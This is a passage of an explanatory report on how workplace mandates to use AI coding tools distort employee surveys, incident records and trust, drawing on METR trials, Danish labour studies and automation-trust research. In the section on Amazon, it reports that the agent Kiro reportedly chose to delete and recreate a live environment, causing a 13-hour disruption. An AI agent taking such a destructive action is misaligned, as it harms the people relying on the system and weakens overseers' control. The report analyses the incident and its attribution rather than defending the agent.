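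Screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. When allowed to use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's code suggestions. Developers may remember the typing they avoided but forget the time they spent on suggestions they rejected. Some also found work with AI less tiring, which may make the time seem shorter.

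The developers had no manager to please, so their mistaken answers were probably honest. But several said that taking part in the trial had sometimes led them to overuse AI unproductively, as a quota might. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether this overuse made the slowdown worse.

The slowdown result is now out of date. Newer tools have replaced those in the trial, and its participants were experts working in code they knew well, the people an assistant is least likely to help. METR's late-2025 trial pointed to a modest speed-up, even though it lost many of the tasks that suited AI. The earlier trial's gap of 39 percentage points between belief and measurement is still relevant, but nobody knows how large the gap is with current agents. METR knows of no other study that collected both beliefs and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. A firm therefore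 can't correct its own survey by subtracting 39 points from the answers.

### Speed, value and what people have heard

Answers also depend on what the survey asks. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR expected a difference because some of the work people do faster with AI adds little value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the project had little need for it. An executive who wants to report a large gain can therefore do so honestly by asking about speed rather than value.

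Even two questions about value that METR had designed to produce equivalent answers gave noticeably different results. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more in at least two answers. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew from the earlier trial that developers overestimate how much AI helps, and so gave more realistic estimates. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may suit their work less well. If METR's explanation is right, what people have heard about a tool affects what they sincerely report about it. That would also apply to staff under a mandate, who have usually heard from their chief executive that AI is transforming the business.

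### Why staff agree with the boss

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges performance subjectively. In the basic model, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough estimate already. An employee can investigate and, by working harder, produce a more accurate one. If no better information will ever arrive, the boss can check the employee's estimate only against their own, and so rewards the employee for coming close to it.

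This is a reasonable way to reward effort, since a careful employee will usually come closer to the boss's figure than a careless one. But an employee who can guess that figure does better by moving their own answer towards it, even if the boss is neither vain nor intolerant. Prendergast concluded that a firm may be better off without incentive pay if that keeps its workers honest.

A simple formula applies the idea to surveys. Suppose an employee thinks a tool saves S hours a week and thinks the manager believes it saves B. The employee reports R. Disagreeing with the manager has an expected cost of k(R − B)², and departing from the truth as the employee sees it has a cost in discomfort of h(R − S)². The report that minimises the total is:

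R = (kB + hS) / (k + h)

The value of k depends on whether the manager will see the answer and whether the answer could affect the employee's career. Suppose S is one hour, B is five hours and h is 1. The values of k below are invented.

| Survey | What the employer can see | k | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Answers without names | 0 | 1.0 hours |
| Confidential | Group results, while a contractor holds the names | 0.25 | 1.8 hours |
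| Visible to managers | Each person's answer | 3 | 4.0 hours |

The visible survey raises the average and also narrows the differences between employees. An employee who thinks the tool saves no time would report saving 3.75 hours, and one who thinks it saves four hours would report 4.75, so a difference of four hours shrinks to one. The manager then learns little about which employees the tool helps, much as a quota of 200 queries hides the difference between light and moderate users.

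The model fits some firms better than others. It assumes that nobody can check the answer, which is roughly true for AI's overall benefit, because nobody observes what the same staff would have done without it. Specific claims are easier to check. At Amazon, an agent had supposedly saved a week on a feature, but reviewers could see that the feature was full of basic problems.

The employee must also know what the boss thinks. A mandate makes that obvious, because a company that tells staff AI is a "fundamental expectation" has more or less announced its opinion of AI.

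The remaining premise, that the answer affects the employee's rewards, clearly holds for promotion applications at Ring, where candidates must describe their use of AI. It doesn't hold for a truly anonymous survey. Confidential surveys fall in between, and there what employees believe about the effect on their rewards matters more than the actual rules. In a team of five, a breakdown by job title and length of service may be enough to identify someone. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, so a firm doesn't need to reward survey answers and could remove any link to performance reviews with little downside.

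Employees may also have reasons to understate the benefit. Shopify's teams had to show that AI could not do a job before they could hire someone for it. A developer there who reports that AI has halved the team's work could weaken the case for hiring a new colleague, or even strengthen the case for a layoff. Anonymity doesn't remove this motive, because management still sees the team's average. At a firm that is both promoting AI and cutting staff, it isn't obvious whether developers' answers overstate or understate the benefit overall.

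### Missing answers

Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 developers find a tool helpful and 40 do not. Half of the satisfied developers answer a survey, but only a fifth of the others do. The firm receives 30 favourable answers and 8 unfavourable ones, and reports that 79% of respondents find the tool helpful. It cannot tell from those 38 answers that satisfied developers were more likely to respond. Without assumptions about the 62 who did not respond, the firm can say only that the true share is between 30% and 92%.

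The formula above also suggests who will stay silent. Even the best compromise between honesty and agreement costs the employee:

kh(B − S)² / (k + h)

An employee's reason to skip the survey grows with the square of their disagreement with the manager. If the manager believes AI saves five hours, an employee who estimates one hour has 16 times as much reason to skip it as one who estimates four. A mandate adds to that reason, because a critic takes some risk with little prospect of reversing a decision that management has already announced.

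Many people ignore surveys without any such reason. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts.

A mandate can also bring critics of AI tools into surveys that would otherwise miss them. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed only engineers who were currently using AI assistants. They warn that this left out people who had tried the tools and given up, which probably made the results too favourable. Under a mandate, many of those people would still be using the tool and could say what was wrong with it. An employer with a mandate could therefore run a more complete survey than researchers who study only people who chose to use the tools, if the tool's critics felt safe enough to answer.

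### Two surveys of developers

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, analysed an anonymous survey of about 8,000 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon. The survey included questions on GitHub Copilot for engineers who considered them relevant. The paper says 2,989 engineers answered these questions, though it gives the number as 2,898 in one place, and describes them as a majority of those with access to Copilot. The researchers also interviewed 11 developers and managers.

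In the survey, 86% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite saving no more than half an hour, while more than 100 saved over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied. A bank could use the same survey to justify keeping its licences or cancelling them, depending on whether it quoted the figure for satisfaction or for time saved.

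The time question also gave respondents no way to report a loss, since its answers ran from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week". The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's trial could not have answered it correctly, even if they had known they were slower. Someone who lost three hours a week would count as zero, which would make any average too high.

Asking engineers only whether AI improves their productivity can miss changes in how it affects their work. Vella and Blincoe surveyed 158 engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, with 95 answering both times. In each round, 84% said that AI had improved their productivity, and 77% of those who answered twice gave the same rating both times. The survey also asked how AI affected mental effort, concentration, and the speed and usefulness of feedback on their work. Among the 94 engineers with complete answers, the share who said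 that AI had made at least one of these worse rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to about 25.

This is a modest change in a small group. Average ratings for mental effort and concentration fell, but neither fall was statistically significant, and the average rating for feedback improved. Most participants had also changed their mix of tools. But changes in these ratings bore no clear relation to changes in reported productivity, so a firm that asked only about productivity would have missed them. Vella and Blincoe say one possible reason for inflated ratings is that participants wanted to give socially acceptable answers. They did not ask about employers' policies, so nobody can compare the participants who had to use AI with those who chose to.

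### Encouragement and reported benefits in Denmark

The largest study to link employers' policies with workers' reports is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). The researchers surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers, in late 2023 and late 2024. Each round went to 115,000 people and produced about 25,000 complete responses. In 2024, about 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use AI chatbots. Encouraged users reported benefits 10% to 40% greater than other users did, across time savings, quality, creativity, the range of tasks they could do and job satisfaction.

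Users reported saving only 2.8% of their working hours on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The figure ranged from 0.6% for teachers who weren't encouraged to use AI to 6.8% for marketing staff who were.

A revised version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, separates encouragement from other measures that employers took.

| What the employer provides | Workers who have used a chatbot at work | Workers who use one daily |
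|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% |
| Encouragement, a company chatbot and training | 93% | 28% |

Encouraged users might report larger benefits because they get more out of the tools, because different people become users, or because encouragement changes their answers. Humlum and Vestergaard expect the change in users to lower the average, since encouragement draws in people with less to gain. Suppose 41 of 100 workers use a chatbot without encouragement and each save 20 minutes a day. Encouragement adds 35 users who each save 10 minutes. If nothing else changed, the average would fall to about 15 minutes. If the 76 users instead report an average of 24 minutes, something else has raised the average by about nine minutes, although comparing 24 with the original 20 shows a rise of only four.

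The difference could reflect a real benefit, since an employer that encourages AI may allow it for more kinds of work, and colleagues may share what they have learned. Fear of managers is unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the invitations came through Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, and not from employers. But workers whose managers praise a tool may come to believe that it saves more time than it does, and they would report this to anyone who asked.

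Consistent with that suspicion, encouragement costs an employer almost nothing yet goes with larger reported benefits, while training or a company chatbot without encouragement goes with smaller ones. If the benefits were real, one might expect training to matter at least as much as encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard offer another explanation, which is also plausible. They suggest that employers who provided training or a chatbot without encouragement were trying to prevent misuse more than to raise productivity, and they found that trained workers more often had new tasks in ethics and compliance.

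Humlum and Vestergaard matched the workers' answers to official pay records and found no effect on earnings, even among people who reported saving more than an hour a day. This doesn't settle whether the reported savings were real, because employers may have kept the gains. The workers' own reports agreed with the records, with 97.7% of users saying that chatbots had not changed their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard take this agreement as a sign that exaggeration doesn't fully explain the reported benefits. The argument is fairly weak, because people can check their pay on a payslip but have no comparable record of how much time they saved.

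The study deals better with missing answers. It offered randomly chosen people different incentives to take part, which brings in some who would otherwise have ignored the survey. The findings did not depend on how willing people were to respond. An employer could copy the method, though incentives may not persuade staff to respond if they fear their manager.

None of these surveys isolates how a mandate affects people's answers. The Danish study comes closest, but it studied encouragement, which is milder than a requirement, and the employers chose their own policies. The surveys also don't compare executives with their staff. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, because they are closer to being experts on the subject. That may work at a firm without a mandate, but a manager who has to meet an adoption target has at least as much reason as the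 staff to report that the tool is a success.

### What logs leave out

Firms can still learn some things that logs don't record, such as how tiring the work is, only by asking developers. Developers in METR's trial were wrong about how much time AI saved, but some may have been right that it made the work easier. A tool that takes slightly longer but leaves people less tired could be worth having.

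In interviews at BNY Mellon, developers described other effects that take time to appear. Chen and colleagues sorted them into six factors, including whether developers can solve problems without interrupting a colleague, how easily others can review their code, whether developers keep their technical expertise and whether they feel that the work is theirs. One developer who was upgrading 30 to 40 software libraries no longer needed to visit Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. A count of pull requests would include the upgrades but not the avoided searches or interruptions to colleagues.

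Surveys can also reveal problems before they appear in other records. In Vella and Blincoe's study, the share of engineers whose main concern about AI was code maintainability rose from 3% to 19% in six months. This doesn't show that the code became harder to maintain, but a count of reverted changes would not have revealed the possible problem.

People who don't use an AI tool can also report the work it creates for them. Among Danish teachers who had not used chatbots, 10% said that AI had given them new work, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. That work belongs in the C of the value formula, but it would not appear in a usage log because the teachers doing it don't use the tool.

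## How mandates affect the reporting and attribution of incidents

Before a failure appears in a firm's count of AI incidents, someone has to detect it, decide that AI contributed and report it. A mandate can affect each of these steps, even though incident records look harder to distort than usage counts or surveys. Customers notice when they can't pay, for example, regardless of what anyone thinks of AI.

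### From failures to records

Suppose AI use contributes to F failures in a quarter. The firm detects a share d of them, staff attribute a share a of the detected ones to AI, and they report a share r of those. The number of AI incidents on record is:

R = F × d × a × r

The figures below are invented.

| | Before the mandate | After the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to which AI contributed | 20 | 40 |
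| Share detected | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of those attributed to AI | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of those reported | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| AI incidents on record | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Recorded incidents fall by 14% after the mandate, while actual failures double. There were about three failures for each recorded incident before the mandate, and there are more than seven afterwards. A manager who didn't know this ratio had changed would estimate about 17 failures from the 5.4 incidents recorded after the mandate.

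Incident records can understate the faults that AI tools cause even when nobody lies. An engineer may truthfully list "missing test" as the cause of an incident and leave out that an AI tool wrote the faulty function. Another may fix a small fault in ten minutes and not log it, because the firm measures output and logging doesn't count toward it.

The opposite error is also possible. If executives start asking about AI after every outage, staff may attribute 80% of the detected failures to it and report 90% of those. The original 20 failures then produce 13 records, twice as many as before, although the tool has not changed. Staff may also blame AI for failures it had nothing to do with, and the formula does not include those.

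A cluster of outages in November 2026 shows how readily people suspect AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix and said AI was not the cause. The NSA's case is less clear. The director of national intelligence linked its outage to the patching of flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language. Someone could call that outage AI-related, but the AI had correctly found a fault and the trouble came from the repair.

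A mandate can also make the record more accurate. Staff who use AI without permission have a reason to hide it, and a mandate removes that reason. A firm that moves everyone to one approved tool also gets logs, which it would not have if people used personal accounts.

### More changes, and faults that nobody sees

A mandate that increases the amount of code will probably increase the number of failures, even if each change is as safe as before. At the company that ordered a doubling of pull requests, He and colleagues found that the share of changes later reverted stayed stable while human review declined. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, so a stable share means roughly three times as many reverts.

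*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, reports that incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual developers' gains. The figures come from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, whose panel covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. The panel is one of the few large sources on incidents inside firms, but it has no comparison group, and incidents per pull request would also rise if firms got better at recording them.

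Public incident databases can't fill the gap. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) uses one and acknowledges that the database mostly captures newsworthy harms and may miss workers' everyday experiences. Another database gathers cases from news reports, and *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) notes that this method cannot capture a company's internal incidents.

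Many costly faults never become incidents. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) linked AI generation of C++ code at a large technology company to a 5% to 8% increase in the use of computing resources. A service that uses 5% more computing resources still works, so nobody gets called to repair it.

Even when a firm notices a failure, its engineers may look for the cause in the wrong place. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes a hypothetical engineer who built a payment service's check for duplicate payments. She later approves AI-generated changes that alter how the service labels each payment. When customers are charged twice, she examines her own check first and finds it working. Ginac predicts that firms that rely heavily on AI will take longer to diagnose such failures, but not longer to detect them.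 No study has tested this. If the prediction is right, attribution will become less reliable as AI use grows, because a tired team may record the first plausible cause it finds.

### Research on errors and silence

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) is a well-known warning that a low error count can be misleading. It studied medication errors in eight units at two hospitals over six months. Investigators found errors by checking patients' charts and collecting reports from staff. Edmondson surveyed the staff about their leaders and teamwork, and a second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and interviewed people there.

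In Edmondson's study of hospital units, those with better-rated leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Staff there talked about mistakes more openly, whereas those in some other units feared blame. Edmondson concluded that the rates partly measured people's willingness to reveal errors. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in the patients they treated. Still, a manager can't tell from a low count of recorded AI incidents alone whether a software team is careful or afraid to report them.

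Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, proposed that managers who fear criticism and believe they know best tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to object. Employees then come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless, so whole workforces keep quiet. The paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) later interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss.

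A mandate could encourage both beliefs, just as it can discourage critics from answering surveys. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) adds that firms now want written accounts of past failures for their AI systems to learn from, and that people may be less willing to give these accounts if they are permanent and traceable. It also cites Tucker and Edmondson's research on front-line staff who fix a problem just enough to keep working but don't address its cause. An engineer who rewrites a bad AI-generated function without reporting it has done much the same.

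Research on troubled software projects comes closer to the setting of AI coding tools:

- Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, ran a role-playing experiment about a failing project. Participants felt more strongly that someone should report the project's true state when its failure would do more harm or when they had seen wrongdoing. That in turn made them feel more responsible for reporting it, and more willing to.
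- Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed software project managers and estimated that 60% of their status reports were biased. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.
- Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) tested whether people report bad news more readily when they can shift the blame. American participants did, but the effect among South Korean participants was not statistically significant.

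The first experiment suggests that staff will report a serious outage but keep small faults to themselves, so a firm would hear least about a tool's everyday problems. The third suggests that a mandate might help, because an engineer who was told to use AI can blame the tool and so may be more willing to report a failure, unless the firm usually classifies such failures as the user's fault.

None of these studies tested an AI mandate, and participants in the role-playing experiments had no jobs at stake. The studies therefore make under-reporting plausible but don't show how large it would be.

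### Amazon and the Financial Times

The most public argument about AI incidents began with a disruption in mid-December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The disruption affected Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China.

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let the AI agent Kiro make changes. According to GeekWire's account of the report, those sources said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

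Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. Amazon said the event was extremely limited and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. It nevertheless introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

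The two sides also disagreed about a second event. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that the event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Anyone who read only the denial might have concluded that nothing had happened.

Several outages hit Amazon's shopping site in early March, including a six-hour outage on 5 March that reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders. The Financial Times reported that a document prepared for a weekly operations meeting on 10 March, where the company discussed the outages, had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the newspaper had seen two versions of the document and said the reference was deleted before the meeting.

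Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. It also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, though Amazon's statement doesn't list them.

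Accounts also conflict over new rules. An email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who later closed the Kirorank leaderboard, reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that there was no such requirement. But internal documents described by CNBC and other outlets referred to "controlled friction" for changes to critical systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary extra approvals and documentation for about 335 systems. Amazon's denial and the reports of extra checks could both be accurate if the checks applied to every change to those systems, regardless of who wrote it or whether they used AI.

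Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, thinks Amazon blamed its engineers to protect the reputation of its AI. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) could not recall AWS ever demanding that the newspaper correct its coverage of a routine outage. That is fair, but newspapers seldom present a routine outage as evidence against a whole technology, so Amazon had more to rebut this time.

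None of this establishes that Amazon's reported goal of 80% weekly use led anyone to conceal an incident. Someone may have deleted the reference to AI because it was embarrassing, or because a closer look showed it was wrong. Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, so it would have a reason to defend the tool even if no employee had a target. An October 2026 Amazon memo, published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, conceded that using usage metrics as targets could do harm, but the only harms it named were cost and complexity.

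### User error and AI error

According to published accounts of the December disruption, an agent decided to delete an environment, an engineer let it act, the engineer's account had too many permissions, and no second person had to approve the action. The disruption might not have happened if any one of these had been different. People who call it "user error" or "AI error" are choosing to emphasize either the engineer's part or the agent's.

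Amazon's test was whether the same failure could have happened without AI. Almost no failure would count as an AI error by that test, since people can also delete environments and follow bad advice. It is more useful to ask whether such failures happen more often with an agent. An engineer with excessive permissions might well pause before deleting a live environment by hand, and a single event can't show how often an agent would do the same.

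*The Quiet Path*, a study of AI incidents at work, used a different test. It counted a trait of the AI system as a cause if the incident would not have happened without that trait, so one incident could have several causes. Analysts who applied the test agreed closely, with a score of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but according to the paper, their judgments can't prove causation.

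The phrase "AI-written code" is narrower still. In December an agent reportedly took an action, and in March a person acted on an AI tool's advice. A firm that counts only failures of AI-written code would count neither incident, while one that counts every failure involving an AI tool would count both. Some research has a similar gap. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company that traces outages to particular code changes, and it leaves out outages that can't be traced to one. That makes sense for predicting which changes are risky, but it would miss outages caused by an agent that breaks something without changing any code.

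A neutral record would describe the event before anyone labeled it. The table shows what such a record might contain, using the published accounts of the December disruption.

| Entry | December 2025 disruption |
|---|---|
| Effect | Cost Explorer interrupted in one region, reportedly for 13 hours |
| Action that triggered it | Deletion and re-creation of an environment, according to the Financial Times' sources |
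| Who or what chose the action | Kiro, according to the same sources |
| Who approved it | Engineers reportedly let Kiro act, but whether anyone saw this step first is not public |
| Permissions | Broader than expected |
| Checks that could have stopped it | Peer review, which Amazon made mandatory afterwards |
| Would it have happened without the tool? | Unknown |
| Who classified the cause, and any stake in the answer | Amazon, which makes and sells Kiro |
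| Later edits to the record | Not public |

When an incident involves advice from AI, the record should also include the advice and the documents it came from. Amazon's outdated wiki page could have misled a person reading it directly, so the right repair may be to fix the page. The log of edits matters because firms have good reasons to revise a first draft. If someone had noted in the March document who removed the reference to AI and on what evidence, there would have been much less to argue about.

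### When AI has a part in almost every change

Suppose AI helps with a share p of a firm's changes, and an AI-assisted change is k times as likely to fail as one made without AI. The share of failures that involve AI is:

pk / (pk + 1 − p)

| Share of changes that use AI | Share of failures involving AI if it adds no risk (k = 1) | If it doubles the risk (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
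| 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

If AI writes 90% of a firm's changes, and those changes are as safe as the ones people write, AI should be involved in about 90% of the firm's outages. If AI-written changes were twice as likely to cause an outage, that share would rise only to about 95%. Staff may reasonably stop mentioning AI in their incident reports because its use is routine.

Comparing failure rates is better than comparing shares, but a mandate makes that harder too, because it leaves few changes made without AI. If 135 of 9,000 changes made with AI fail, and 10 of 1,000 made without it do, the failure rates are 1.5% and 1%, and the tool appears to raise the risk by half. But with only 10 failures, the true rate for changes made without AI could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the gap may be chance. Those 1,000 changes are also likely to be unusual, perhaps because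 the code was too delicate to give to an agent.

A firm can't determine whether AI was involved by inspecting the faults. In the interviews for *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), 8 of 20 practitioners and researchers thought many faults in AI-generated code resemble those that people make, although almost all of them had also seen faults peculiar to AI. It helps to label saved changes that involved AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used such labels to find AI-written code in more than 6,000 repositories, but acknowledges that they don't cover all AI-assisted work.

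Tran and colleagues avoided the problem because their company logs the origin of code byte by byte as it is written. The log tracks each piece of code through review and into the running system, so the record of who wrote it depends little on what people remember or admit. It can also show that a change was 30% AI-written, which a yes-or-no label would hide. By April 2026, AI had generated nearly 70% of the submitted code whose origin was known. The log doesn't cover AI advice that a person carries out by hand, as in Amazon's March incident, and it can't establish why code failed.

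### Protected reporting

Aviation has long persuaded people to report mistakes that could end their careers. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

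EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory for some events and voluntary for others. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, cites it as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with non-punitive treatment. The regulation requires identifying details to be removed and a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. Employers may still act against someone for wilful misconduct or for gravely disregarding an obvious risk.

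A software firm could copy much of this. Engineers would send reports to a reliability team that has no adoption target, and that team would remove names before passing the reports to managers who do have a target. An engineer could then admit to accepting an agent's script without reading it, and the firm would promise not to use the admission in a performance review. The promise would not cover someone who knowingly bypassed access controls. The firm would also have to avoid rewarding teams for low incident counts, because such rewards would again give engineers a reason to stay silent.

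The American system for reporting aviation incidents depends heavily on the independence of NASA, which runs it but neither employs the pilots nor enforces the rules. An employer that mandates AI use also pays the staff and already has logs showing who ran which agent, so it can't offer real anonymity. It can only promise how it will use what it knows, and employees may not believe it.

Anonymity is also hard to combine with a detailed record, because the details can identify someone in a small team, as they can in a staff survey. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests giving different readers different levels of detail, so a firm might let investigators see the full record and circulate only a summary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how best to support voluntary reporting among the questions that still need research.

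Better reporting will also make the record look worse at first. Suppose the firm in the invented example, with its 40 failures, introduces protected reporting, and staff go back to attributing half of the detected failures to AI and report 90% of those. The number of recorded incidents triples from 5.4 to 16.2, even though the number of failures has not changed. An executive who did not expect this might cancel the reporting scheme or the AI tool.

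Voluntary reports can show how things go wrong but not how often, because nobody knows what share of failures they cover. To estimate how often, the firm needs to audit a random sample of the failures it has detected, whatever their recorded cause, using reviewers who don't answer to whoever owns the mandate. If the reviewers find that AI contributed to 20 of the sampled failures, and only 3 of those were recorded as AI incidents, the firm is recording about 15% of the AI-related failures it detects. Dividing the 5.4 recorded incidents by 0.15 gives 36, the number of AI-related failures the firm had detected. An estimate from 20 cases is rough, and the audit can't find the four failures that nobody noticed.

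## How required use changes trust in AI tools

Incident records depend on people noticing faults, and how closely people check an AI tool's work depends partly on how much they trust it. A mandate can raise that trust if people find the tool better than they expected, or lower it if they see more of its mistakes. People may also use the tool every day without changing their opinion of it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

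Trust is a belief about a tool, which makes it different from reliance, which is an act. A developer who merges an agent's code without reading it is relying on the agent, but may be doing so out of haste rather than confidence. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See described trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) made the same distinction in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*. They measured trust with a survey rather than by the share of suggestions that programmers accept, because accepting a suggestion is behaviour.

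Lee and See used "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Under a mandate, people may have to rely on a tool they don't trust, so it is more useful to compare how much they rely on the tool with how reliable it is for the task.

A developer's average acceptance rate can hide poor calibration. Suppose 70 of a tool's 100 suggestions are correct and two developers each accept 70. One reads the suggestions carefully and accepts 65 correct ones and 5 wrong ones. The other accepts 70 at random, so about 49 are correct and 21 are wrong. Both accept suggestions as often as the tool is right, but only the careful developer can tell which ones to accept.

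In their 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined "misuse" as relying on automation too much and "disuse" as neglecting automation that would help. They used "abuse" for cases in which designers or managers impose automation without due regard for how it affects people's performance, and warned that this can lead to both misuse and disuse. A mandate to use AI tools is abuse in this sense only if managers impose it without due regard for those effects. But a mandate meant to correct disuse can easily lead people to rely on the tools too much.

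### When a rule requires people to accept suggestions

Suppose again that 70 of 100 suggestions are correct, but the employer now requires the developer to accept 90. Even a developer who can spot every mistake must accept at least 20 wrong suggestions, because there are only 70 correct ones. If the tool makes c correct suggestions and the rule requires A acceptances, the smallest possible number of wrong ones accepted is:

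max(0, A − c)

Real developers also misjudge some suggestions. Suppose a developer who is free to choose accepts 63 of the 70 correct suggestions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Suppose also that, to reach 90, the developer picks another 21 at random from the 31 rejected suggestions.

| | Free to choose | Must accept 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted | 63 | About 68 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 6 | About 22 |
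| Net time saved, if a correct one saves 10 minutes and a wrong one costs 30 | 450 minutes | About 10 minutes |

The acceptance rate rises from 69% to 90%, but almost all of the benefit disappears. The developer may well trust the tool less after spending hours repairing code they would rather have rejected, even though a manager might take the higher acceptance rate as a sign of growing trust.

Most known quotas don't require people to accept what the AI produces. MedTech's staff had to make queries but didn't have to act on the answers. Coinbase's target for the share of code that AI generates comes closer to requiring acceptance, but a developer can meet such a target by asking for more suggestions and keeping the good ones. That takes time, so the pressure to accept bad code is probably greatest near a deadline.

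Forcing people to rely on a tool can also improve their work, if they have been rejecting too much good advice.

### Three weeks with a compulsory algorithm

In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues studied sales staff at a large online education company in China. When the staff booked trial lessons for prospective students, they could choose a teacher from a list or let a new algorithm choose. They used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, and often for the students least likely to buy.

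This habit can make a good algorithm look bad. In a hypothetical example, a worker has 50 strong leads, of whom 30% will buy, and 50 weak leads, of whom 10% will buy. It makes no difference here whether the worker or the algorithm picks the teacher.

| Method | Strong leads | Weak leads | Expected sales | Sales rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, for the leads the worker gives it | 4 | 16 | 2.8 | 14% |
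| By hand, for the rest | 46 | 34 | 17.2 | 21.5% |
| Algorithm, for every lead | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20% |

The algorithm and the worker are equally good, but the algorithm's sales rate looks about a third lower because the worker gives it weak leads. Seeing that rate, the worker may keep giving it weak leads, which keeps its results poor. Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, calls this a "vicious cycle" in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Requiring the worker to use the algorithm for every lead breaks the cycle.

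The company ran the experiment with 171 sales staff for about three weeks from the end of May 2019. It changed the booking screen so that 59 could book only through the algorithm and 53 only by hand, and left the other 59 free to choose. The three groups had similar seniority, leads and earlier use of the algorithm.

In the month after the experiment, the forced group used the algorithm for 15.8 percentage points more of its bookings than it otherwise would have, judging by the group that had been free throughout. That was an increase of roughly three-quarters from the forced group's starting share of about 21%. Thirty of the 171 staff left during the experiment, but the forced and free groups lost similar shares, so the result is unlikely to come from people quitting because they disliked the algorithm.

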